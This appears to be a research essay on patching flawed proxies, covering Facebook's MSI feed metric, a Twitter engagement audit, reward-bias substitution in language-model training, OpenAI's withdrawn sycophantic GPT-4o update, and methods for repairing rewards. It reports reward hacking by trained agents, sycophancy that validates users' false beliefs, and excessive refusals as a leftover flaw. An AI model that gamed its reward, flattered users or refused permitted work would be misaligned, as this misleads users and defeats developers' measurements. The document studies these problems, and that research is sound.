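Meanwhile publishers and politicians had learned what the points rewarded. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its pieces on animals and self-care did poorly. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks but that "you use what works". Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, describe a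 cruder trick, commenting with a single full stop, which counted 15 times as much as a like until Facebook stopped counting such comments in 2020.

Facebook corrected its Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) metric in stages. It had counted every emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, before it introduced MSI, and cut this to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. A proposal to lower their weight circulated, but managers preferred not to distinguish between emotions. In 2020 the company cut all reactions to 1.5 likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not change.

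Penalties were also too weak to demote the highest-scoring posts. When Facebook's software classified a post as bad, it could halve the post's score. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Half of a score that high was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

The most important correction concerned resharing. Part of MSI gave a post extra points if the software predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, giving this part less weight reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for civic and health posts. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed going further. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with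 MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

There is good evidence that some parts of the MSI formula, introduced in 2018, promoted bad posts, because Facebook altered those parts and measured the result. The evidence that MSI made public debate nastier is weaker. It rests on what parties and publishers told Facebook, and they had their own reasons to blame the algorithm. Nieman Lab, a journalism site at Harvard, reported data from early 2019 in which divisive topics and angry reactions dominated Facebook news, but cautioned that such content might have increased even without the change. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%, but over a period that began with the Catalan crisis of autumn 2017, before MSI existed.

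Facebook's own comparison groups could not have settled the matter. A user kept on the old feed still sees posts from a political party that has turned negative to suit the new feed, so both groups are exposed to the change in what people write. If the main damage came through publishers' behaviour, an experiment on individual users would largely miss it.

### An audit of Twitter's engagement ranking

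*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a cleaner test of a narrower question: whether Twitter's ranking gave people the tweets they said they wanted. Smitha Milli and colleagues carried out the audit in February 2023 with 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Because both sets were collected for the same person at the same moment, differences between them reflect the ranking rather than the person's tastes.

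The algorithm's picks were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings). In the political tweets it picked, authors expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, a large difference. Participants also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection, by 0.17 standard deviations.

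Asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, people rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than tweets in date order, but rated its political choices 0.18 lower. Engagement was therefore of some use as a proxy, but it failed on politics, the same area where Facebook had been reducing the weight it gave to comments and shares.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a replacement metric. For each person, they scored roughly 20 tweets as 1 if the person wanted such tweets, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want them, then built a feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, hostility, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

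Nearly all of the drop in hostility, however, came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The new feed also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with the engagement feed. People got the more pleasant feed they had asked for, partly because it showed them less from those they disagreed with. The new metric did not account for contact with the other side.

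A small change to the simulation gave better results. With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the first version broke ties at random. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards a political out-group, hostile content fell sharply and people's exposure to their own side did not rise. The total score from users' own ratings stayed the same because the change only swapped tweets with equal scores.

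The re-ranking was exploratory and drew on a tiny pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. A platform choosing from thousands might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. The audit also covers a single moment, so it cannot show how writers would respond once they learned that the metric had changed, and such responses caused much of the trouble with MSI.

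### Were these only patches on an engagement goal?

Many of the industry's critics read this history more harshly. Facebook fought spam from game invitations, then clickbait, then fake news, then misinformation. In their view, the early campaigns were justified and the later ones doubtful or overdone, but the system still maximised engagement throughout, so new problems kept arising. Warzel reached a similar conclusion in *The Algorithm Tweaks Won't Save Us*, arguing from the events of 2018 that Facebook's feed served its users badly both before and after the change.

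The argument contrasts feeds with search engines, which also earn their money from advertising. A search company counts it as a success when someone quickly clicks a result and does not come back during that session, whereas a feed's owner wants people to stay. So relying on advertising does not by itself force a company to maximise the time people spend on its service. The proposed remedies are therefore to separate the staff who rank posts from those who sell advertisements, to choose a metric other than engagement from the outset, or to charge a subscription and carry no advertisements. Some would also have scientists test how prolonged use affects mental health, and would rank posts to favour socially cohesive ideas over the issues that split a country.

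The contrast is useful but limited, because a short visit is harder to interpret on a feed than on a search engine. People usually bring a question to a search engine, so leaving quickly suggests they found the answer. People often open a feed without a question and may leave quickly because they are content, bored or disgusted, so a feed optimised for short visits could meet its target by being dull.

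The claim that the goal never changed is half right historically. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can maximise something: company-wide targets, team goals over six to twelve months, the tests used to decide whether to launch a feature, and the ranking formula itself. YouTube changed its formula and added penalties for clickbait, but from 2012 to 2016 it also had a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, according to Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*. Facebook did give its product teams a new goal in 2018 and accepted a loss of viewing time, but that goal still rewarded engagement, in the form of comments and reshares.

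Clickbait provides the best evidence that patches can achieve something. Facebook withheld several of its quality penalties from a random group of users, and found that the penalties on clickbait and on pages stuffed with advertisements mattered most. After a month, these users were more active than everyone else and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. Similarly, when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos in 2015, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered, and by three months it was higher than in a comparison group without the change. Both results come from comparison groups that ran for months or years, so they are better evidence of cause than almost anything else in this history.

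The successful patches targeted content that was also bad for business, but only slowly. Clickbait gets clicks at first, but people gradually learn not to click. Even so, such a patch can easily fail to launch, because platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks, and removing clickbait looks like a loss over that period. The critics have a stronger case where a patch seems likely to reduce engagement permanently. Zuckerberg's condition for the resharing fix concerned this kind of loss, and a similar change took well over a year to spread beyond the first few topics and countries.

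### What the large platforms optimise now

Surveys have spread since YouTube adopted them. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used survey answers about individual posts in their ranking. But engagement still dominates. A 2025 review, *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, describes platforms' business models as dependent on capturing attention for advertisers.

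Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes the aim as showing people what they will find "most valuable and relevant". The significant predictions it lists are nearly all about behaviour: whether someone will scroll past a post, skip a video, open a story full-screen, follow a link and stay on the other site, or click "show more". One predicts a strong intent to engage with a particular friend or page, which seems to continue the idea behind MSI. Meta does not give the weights of these predictions. It mentions separate processes that limit problematic content, but none of the listed predictions concerns relations between groups.

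*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports direct measurements from the survey of 715 X users described earlier, conducted in September and October 2024. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with the values expressed by accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm boosted. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

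Epstein and colleagues suspect that ranking software may treat an angry reply as a sign of interest and show the user more posts of the same kind. They have not tested this causally. In their engagement data, which came from only 149 people, likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies matched them barely or, for Democrats, not at all. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. According to the weights reported for August 2026, X had reduced the ratio to about ten.

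## What happens when a language model's reward is patched?

Patching a language model's reward often reduces the flaw it targets, but sometimes makes a different flaw worse. Researchers can isolate a patch's effect more easily in a language model than in a feed, because they can train the same model with and without the patch and compare the results.

The most familiar flaw is a bias towards length. People who compare two answers tend to pick the longer one, so reward models learn to give extra points for length, and the language models trained on those points become wordy. An obvious patch is to subtract points for every word. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined what else changes when developers do this. They use the term "bias substitution" for when developers remove one flaw from a reward and optimisation moves to another flaw that is correlated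 with it.

### Why removing one flaw can feed another

A reward model learns whatever the preferred answers in its training data had in common, including accuracy but also length, a confident tone and agreement with the user. Wang and colleagues call these surface traits "survivor features" because they survive when a complicated human judgement is reduced to a single number. Each trait correlates somewhat with quality, and the traits tend to correlate with one another.

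A language model that is unsure of an answer often writes more, adding qualifications and alternatives. Reward models tend to mark this hedging down, and they score the same answer higher if it comes with a higher confidence rating. With an unpatched reward, a hedge loses points for sounding unsure but gains some back for length. Once developers penalise length, a hedge loses points for both, and the model can raise its score most easily by leaving it out.

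Length is also correlated with flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. Answers that took the poster's side anyway were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and between posts. A length penalty might therefore favour flattery. But this is only a correlation, and when the same models had to give a bare verdict on the poster, the verdicts had no clear relation to the length of their answers.

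### A length penalty in practice

Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea by training a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with this reward:

penalised reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

A token is a word or part of a word, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 8, a 25-token hedge lowers the reward by two points, enough to cancel an 88% preference under the Bradley–Terry rule.

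The researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to one request and training makes the above-average ones more likely. They trained four models at each of three penalty strengths (0, 4 and 8), using different random seeds. They then tested the models on TriviaQA and MMLU. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions that the models answered in their own words, and the researchers also had them state how likely each answer was to be right. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

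| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA answers correct | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU answers correct | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers dropped when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but at λ = 8 the models were also more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Their stated confidence became less informative too, as the chance that a correct answer had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Checking only length and MMLU would have missed these problems. The models trained without a penalty had none of them, so the penalty was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

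It is less certain how well the figures fit the idea that pressure moved from length to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from the models being wrong more often without lowering their confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly measure whether training had come to depend more on a confident tone, and the experiment doesn't settle why accuracy fell. With four runs at λ = 8, the uncertainty range for TriviaQA accuracy is wide, from 29% to 52%. The experiment also covers one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts, with every answer cut off at 256 tokens during training.

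Flattery, measured by how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that the rate was already too high to rise much. Whatever the reason, a correlation between two flaws was not enough to predict which flaw training would make worse. Lamparth and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Miao and colleagues, who applied the same kind of penalty to three other models and found that excessive refusals became the main remaining problem. That finding rests on examples, not a measured comparison with unpenalised models.

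### The possible outcomes of a patch

Lamparth and colleagues classify patches by what happened to the true objective and whether any flaw the patch did not target changed.

| True objective | Other flaws stay the same | Another flaw changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

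They count the λ = 8 models as a case of harmful substitution because they take TriviaQA accuracy as the true objective. If the true objective were the MMLU score, which barely moved, the same models would be a case of neutral substitution.

In a contaminated success, the patch does more good than harm, but another flaw shifts. This is the outcome developers are most likely to mistake for a clean success, and the shifted flaw remains for the next round of patching.

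A patch can overcorrect because the penalty is too strong, in which case a weaker one will work. It can also overcorrect because the penalised trait carries real information, as length does when a question needs a long answer, and then no strength of penalty will help. Developers can tell which cause applies by trying a range of penalty strengths and checking whether any of them improves on the unpatched reward.

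In 2025, Bu and colleagues reported a likely case of overcorrection or substitution. They balanced the training comparisons so that longer answers didn't win more often than shorter ones. The resulting model's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before any reward training, and an AI judge preferred the unpatched model's answers 45% to 25%. It is unclear which of the two outcomes this was, because nobody measured the other flaws.

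### Why tests on a fixed set of answers cannot tell the outcomes apart

Developers usually check a patched reward model on a fixed collection of answers, for example by counting how often it scores the better of two answers higher. But the language model does not choose from that collection. It starts from its own habits and shifts towards whatever scores well. If training fully succeeds in maximising the score minus the charge for drifting, the result is:

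chance of an answer after training ∝ chance before training × e^(score ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for drifting, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The outcome depends on what the model originally tended to write, which the fixed collection does not record.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting models with the same reward, patch, true objective and test answers. Any statistic calculated from the test answers is therefore the same for all four, even if the tester knows each answer's true value. Yet training leads to success with one model, contaminated success with another, substitution with a third and overcorrection with the fourth.

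The proof uses a simplified case in which the traits of answers follow bell curves and the reward is a weighted sum of them. There, the effect of removing length from the reward comes down to one line:

change in another trait = −(weight removed from length ÷ β) × (covariance of that trait with length)

The covariance is taken over the starting model's own answers. It is positive if the trait tends to rise with length and negative if it tends to fall. Suppose the weight removed equals β. If the model's longer answers contain more hedges, the covariance between length and confidence might be −0.3, and the patch then raises confidence by 0.3. If its longer answers are as confident as its short ones, the patch doesn't change confidence. Likewise, the patch lowers accuracy if the longer answers were more accurate, and raises it if the extra length was mostly padding with mistakes in it. Combining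 the two possibilities for confidence with the two for accuracy gives all four outcomes.

This proves that a fixed test cannot guarantee a good outcome, but not that such tests are useless. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models of varying quality and optimised language models against each. The reward models' accuracy on a fixed benchmark correlated with how well the optimised language models performed, at 0.61 to 0.75 depending on the method. That is useful for choosing between reward models, but a patch could easily pass the test and still fail in training.

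Huang and colleagues published a patch that removes the overall relationship between reward and answer length. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models and had each pick the best of 64 answers to every question. Across all the answers pooled together, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the *same* question, its average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The same-question correlation is the relevant one here, because each model chooses only among answers to one question, while the pooled figure also compares answers to different questions. With one of the five reward models, the share of maths problems answered correctly fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Most of the other effects on quality were small, and some were positive.

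### Thirty published fixes and a better test

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on removing flaws from rewards. In five, the true objective fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the reviewers' own re-test. Another 12 reported that the retrained model had improved, but did not measure enough of the other flaws to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate the effect of the fix on the trained model. None of the 30 measured confidence in the retrained model's answers, even though it is one of the traits most likely to shift when length is penalised.

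Some of the fixes may have worked without counting as certified successes here. To count, a fix must improve the true objective and leave every other listed flaw unchanged, and most researchers were not trying to show that. Some newer methods are designed to separate the causes of human approval from all irrelevant traits at once, including those in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025).

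Lamparth and colleagues recommend a test that takes fairly little compute. Developers use the patched reward either to run a short round of training or to pick the highest-scoring of many answers written by a model. They do the same with the unpatched reward, then compare the two sets of answers for quality, length, confidence and flattery. The judge of quality should not share the reward's criteria. Developers should repeat the test with at least two unrelated starting models. They should also report how widely the reward's scores are spread before and after the patch, because a patch that halves every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. A second theorem shows that this kind of comparison can identify the outcome if the list of flaws is complete and the testers can measure the true objective. Neither condition fully holds in practice, so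 a pass only means that no substitution occurred among the flaws on the list.

### Length is easier to fix than flattery

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how five reward models handle several flaws. The results are mixed, and they are not independent confirmation because three of the researchers also wrote *Reward Bias Substitution*.

They found that earlier patches for length had overcorrected, replacing a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones that sometimes led models to choose wrong answers. They gave each reward model a correct and an incorrect answer to a school maths problem, then repeated the test with a much wordier version of the correct answer. An older model chose the correct answer 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was wordy. Four newer models, whose makers had curated the training data to remove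 this preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy. The worst affected, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 81% to 56%.

Hedging caused a similar problem. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", reward models less often preferred it to a wrong answer stated without hedging, by 22.6 percentage points on average.

A simple correction to the reward models' internal representations mostly removed both problems. It raised the Allen Institute model's score from 56% to about 76% without hurting its performance on concise answers, and it nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging. When the researchers combined several corrections, average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, so patching one flaw need not do much damage elsewhere. But the benchmark is a fixed set of answers. The length correction also did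 well when the reward models chose among 64 fresh answers, though nobody checked whether the chosen answers had become more confident or more flattering.

The same approach failed on flattery. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured answers that agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time. On one set of questions, correcting for agreement in one model reduced its acceptance of wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%. But on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, its acceptance of *correct* suggestions fell from 57% to 17%. Users are often right, so the model's tendency to agree overlaps with its ability to recognise a good answer, and a simple subtraction removes some of both.

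### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users, which AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added another, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said the company had mistakenly given too much weight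 to short-term feedback.

OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, but an invented example shows how adding a signal can make the total reward favour flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 3 points and a flattering one 2, while the thumbs signal gives them 1 and 3 respectively. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2, the honest answer wins by 3.2 to 2.6. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 3.8 to 3.6, even though the main signal's scores have not changed.

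OpenAI was adding a source of information rather than removing a flaw, so this isn't strictly bias substitution. It is closer to the earlier example of a chatbot that becomes less candid when its developers start to reward clarity. OpenAI's explanation is also its own early assessment, without a published experiment that tests each change separately.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI decided to launch the update based on the evaluations and the user trial.

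Unlike the fixed tests that Lamparth and colleagues criticise, the user trial used answers from the retrained model. It failed because it did not measure flattery. Worse, one of its measures was the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same feedback that the update had started to reward. People who enjoy flattery will approve of it both in training and in the trial, so the trial was almost certain to favour the same answers as the reward.

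OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to block launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to reward long-term satisfaction more heavily, which is also a proxy, though probably a better one.

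### Measurements of flattery since then

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, was much less sycophantic by the company's own measurements. The *GPT-5 System Card* lists reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances, and *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, quotes the figures. On a set of messages chosen to invite flattery, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Both tests measured the model's own new answers, so they are good evidence that the targeted behaviour became rarer. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the change but raises the concern that training against one visible behaviour could eventually produce flattery that is harder to notice. A fall in the measured rate cannot rule out that risk.

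Some users then complained that GPT-5 was too formal. OpenAI responded by making it warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". The company said it had found no rise in sycophancy in internal tests, according to a statement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its forum. The person who started the thread was already complaining that "Great question!" was appearing where it hadn't before. Still, Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training five models on warmer conversations made them about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false beliefs. OpenAI described its own change as subtle, so the effect may well have been smaller.

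Flattery also remained common across models from several companies. Cheng and colleagues had collected the Reddit data for a study of how flattering chatbots affect people, and Reddit users had judged every poster in it to be at fault. The eight models still sided with the poster in 39% of their written answers, and they cleared the poster 44% of the time when they gave only a verdict. The two measures disagreed on more than a quarter of cases, so a patch that lowers one could leave much of the flattery that the other detects.

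## When does repeated patching work?

Repeated patching works when designers notice the damage early and correct the proxy before the system has changed much. The bleak results about fixed proxies don't rule this out, because they apply to a system that optimises one proxy as far as it can. A company can instead change its metric after a month, look at what happens, and change it again.

There is a good case for repeated patching. A flawed proxy usually contains a lot of correct information, so repairing the part that failed can take much less work than starting again. Designers also learn from a failure that they valued something they forgot to specify, which they could hardly have discovered by thinking harder at the start. Some patches have also lasted. Facebook's clickbait penalties still had benefits after two years, and GPT-5 flattered users much less than GPT-4o did.

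### Updating the proxy before the system moves too far

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a model to show how a fixed proxy fails, then prove in a version of the same model that a series of patches can succeed. In this version, designers check the system at regular intervals, and each time they can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

In the worst case, these checks achieve nothing. A system could give up a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, so U would fall before the first check, and the only safe choice would be to switch the system off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is "efficient", meaning that it doesn't destroy resources. An efficient feed may still reduce diversity, but only in exchange for more of something the proxy includes.

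The designers then need to know how much each attribute matters at the moment, which the model calls its sensitivity:

sensitivity = gain in U from a small rise in the attribute ÷ resources that the rise uses

In the four-attribute feed, where U is a plain sum and resource use grows with the square of each attribute, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 ÷ (2 × its level). Suppose revenue and engagement quality are at 3.74 and diversity and well-being are at 6. The first two have a sensitivity of 0.134 and the other two 0.083. Moving one unit of resources from diversity to revenue adds 0.131 to revenue and takes 0.084 from diversity, so U rises. When all four attributes are at 5, the same move lowers U slightly.

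Theorem 3 turns this into a rule for choosing a proxy. If the proxy can include only two attributes, the designers should pick the two with the highest sensitivities and value them as U does when all other attributes are held at their present levels. Within some region around the present state, any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises U. By Proposition 4, if the system moves slowly enough to stay in that region between checks, the designers can keep U rising by choosing a new proxy at each check.

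This process can stall before it reaches the best state. If revenue, engagement quality and diversity are all at 4 and well-being is at 7.21, three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, and the theorem no longer determines which two to choose. Proposition 5 avoids this by also requiring the system to hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. The designers then build each proxy from the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one. The table shows what happens in the feed if the system finishes optimising each proxy before the next check.

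| Proxy | Revenue (A) | Engagement quality (B) | Diversity (C) | Well-being (D) | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7.21 | 19.21 |
| A + D | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
| A + B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.83 |
| C + D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each of these proxies mentions only half of what people value, yet together they reach the best possible state in three steps.

### What the designers have to measure

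To follow this procedure, designers need to know:

- every attribute that people value, including those that no current metric covers
- the sensitivity of each one at each check, which depends on both its value to people and its cost in resources
- how far the system can move before the order of the sensitivities changes
- for Proposition 5, whether each attribute outside the proxy is staying constant

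Neth objects that this assumes away the original problem. Designers use proxies because they can't measure some attributes, and calculating a sensitivity requires measuring the true objective itself. If they could measure both, they would have little reason to use a proxy. Neth also points out that the result relies on compactness, an assumption he had already rejected as too strong.

The objection is serious for anyone who wants to use the procedure as a recipe, but Theorem 3 requires slightly less than full measurement. Designers have to know which few attributes matter most at the margin and how to trade them off against each other. People can sometimes judge that a feed has plenty of advertising and too little variety without a precise scale for either. Knowing when to patch is harder. In the feed, well-being becomes more urgent than revenue when all four attributes pass 5, but A + B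 rises smoothly through that point, so someone has to watch well-being separately to notice the change.

Neth accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent failure. He adds that designers can require a system to do well on several proxies at once, although the set may still omit something nobody can measure.

### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Engineers often repair rewards by hand. They write a reward, train a system, see what goes wrong and edit the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this cycle with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It needs a reward that a person has written and a reference policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the reference policy can be crude, such as an imitation of a few human drivers. Each round goes as follows:

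1. The program trains a policy to score as highly as it can on the current reward.
2. It records complete runs of this policy and of the reference policy, and a judge compares them in pairs.
3. From the judge's choices, it learns a correction to add to the original reward at each step of a run.
4. It adds the correction and starts again.

In the third step, when the judge prefers a run that the reward had ranked lower, the program could raise the reward for the preferred run or lower it for the other one. The method favours lowering. If the original reward ranked a pair correctly, the method penalises changes to either run's reward. If the ranking was wrong, it penalises only changes to the preferred run's reward. These penalties weaken as comparisons accumulate, so enough evidence can override them.

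In one test, a robot should water tomatoes scattered over a grid. The reward counts tomatoes that look watered, and standing at a sprinkler makes them look watered, so the trained robot goes to the sprinkler and stays there. The reference policy waters only three tomatoes, but the judge prefers it. The program lowers the reward for the sprinkler but not for tomatoes, so the next robot has a reason to look for all of them. When the researchers removed the penalties, the program instead raised the reward for the three tomatoes that the reference policy had watered, and the robot stopped exploring the rest of the grid.

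The other three tests used simulators. A reward for pandemic policy left out the political damage from lockdowns, and one for insulin treatment gave money more weight than the patient's health. A reward for traffic measured average speed, so self-driving cars blocked a slip road to keep the motorway fast.

After two rounds of repair, the method did much better than learning a reward from scratch in every test except traffic, where the two performed equally well. Two rounds took 722 comparisons in the tomato test and 12,482 in the pandemic test. Learning from scratch was also unstable. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato test, the learned function rewarded the robot for entering any square with a tomato, so the robot stayed on one square and collected the reward repeatedly. The researchers later repeated the main comparison with nine random seeds, and no rival method significantly outperformed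 repair at any point after the first round.

These results are encouraging because the researchers retrained the policy after each repair and scored it on the full true reward, so any bias substitution would have lowered the score. But the judge was simulated and based its answers on the true reward, with some random error. A human judge would have to recognise the better run without access to that reward. When the researchers doubled the judge's noise setting in the tomato test, so that a comparison it used to get right 90% of the time came out right only 75% of the time, the repaired policy got worse.

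The repaired reward was still a proxy. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on it for longer than they had during the repairs, the insulin policy eventually got worse. The method also failed in the tomato test when the starting reward was random, which supports the idea that patching works best on a proxy that is mostly right.

### Training against many plausible rewards at once

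Designers can patch a flaw only after it has caused a failure. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) try to protect a system against failures that nobody has seen yet. They treat the true reward as unknown and train the system to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits what the designers know.

What the designers know is a correlation, r. Across the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Many different rewards fit this condition. For any new policy, the researchers work out which of them would be the most damaging, and this gives a lower limit on how much the new policy improves on the reference policy:

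guaranteed gain = r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

P is the new policy's average proxy score, in standard deviations above the reference policy. D is a chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's. The first term adds the gain from the part of the true reward that the proxy tracks, and the second subtracts the most harm that the rest could do. With P = 1, D = 2 and r = 0.8, the guaranteed gain is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 standard deviations of the true reward. If r is only 0.6, the result is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the new policy might be worse than the reference policy. The guarantee covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes shows, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be for any other behaviour.

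Liu and colleagues compared this with ORPO, an earlier method that optimises one proxy but penalises departures from the reference policy. They used the tomato, traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, plus a language-model task in which a small reward model was the proxy for a larger one. The reference policy scores 0 on both measures below.

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, robust training | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, robust training |
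|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Robust training improved the worst case in all five tasks, by a large margin in two. On the true reward, it beat the reference policy in every task, but it beat ORPO in only two. It lost to ORPO in the other three because it also had to account for rewards that turned out not to be the true one. Its worst case still stayed below zero in every task, so designers could not have been certain beforehand, for any task, that the new policy would be an improvement.

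Many of the worst-case rewards are probably absurd, so the researchers tried a narrower version, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This produced worst cases above zero, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. But when they tested the same policies against rewards that included features missing from the training, such as the political cost of lockdowns, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The stronger guarantee depended on having listed every feature that mattered.

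Designers also have to choose r, which they can't calculate without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. In the traffic and tomato tasks, moderate values of 0.3 to 0.4 worked best, while setting r to 0.9 put too much trust in the proxy. The narrower version does help designers somewhat with patching, because it shows which feature's weight would do the most damage. In traffic this was usually the distance between vehicles, so designers could sensibly look there for the next flaw.

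### Stopping before the true objective falls

Designers can also keep an imperfect proxy and optimise it less. In 2023 Gao and colleagues trained language models against reward models that had learned from a "gold standard" reward, which stood in for the true objective. As training went on, the gold-standard score rose and then fell. This pattern, known as an over-optimisation curve, was less pronounced with larger reward models and more training data.

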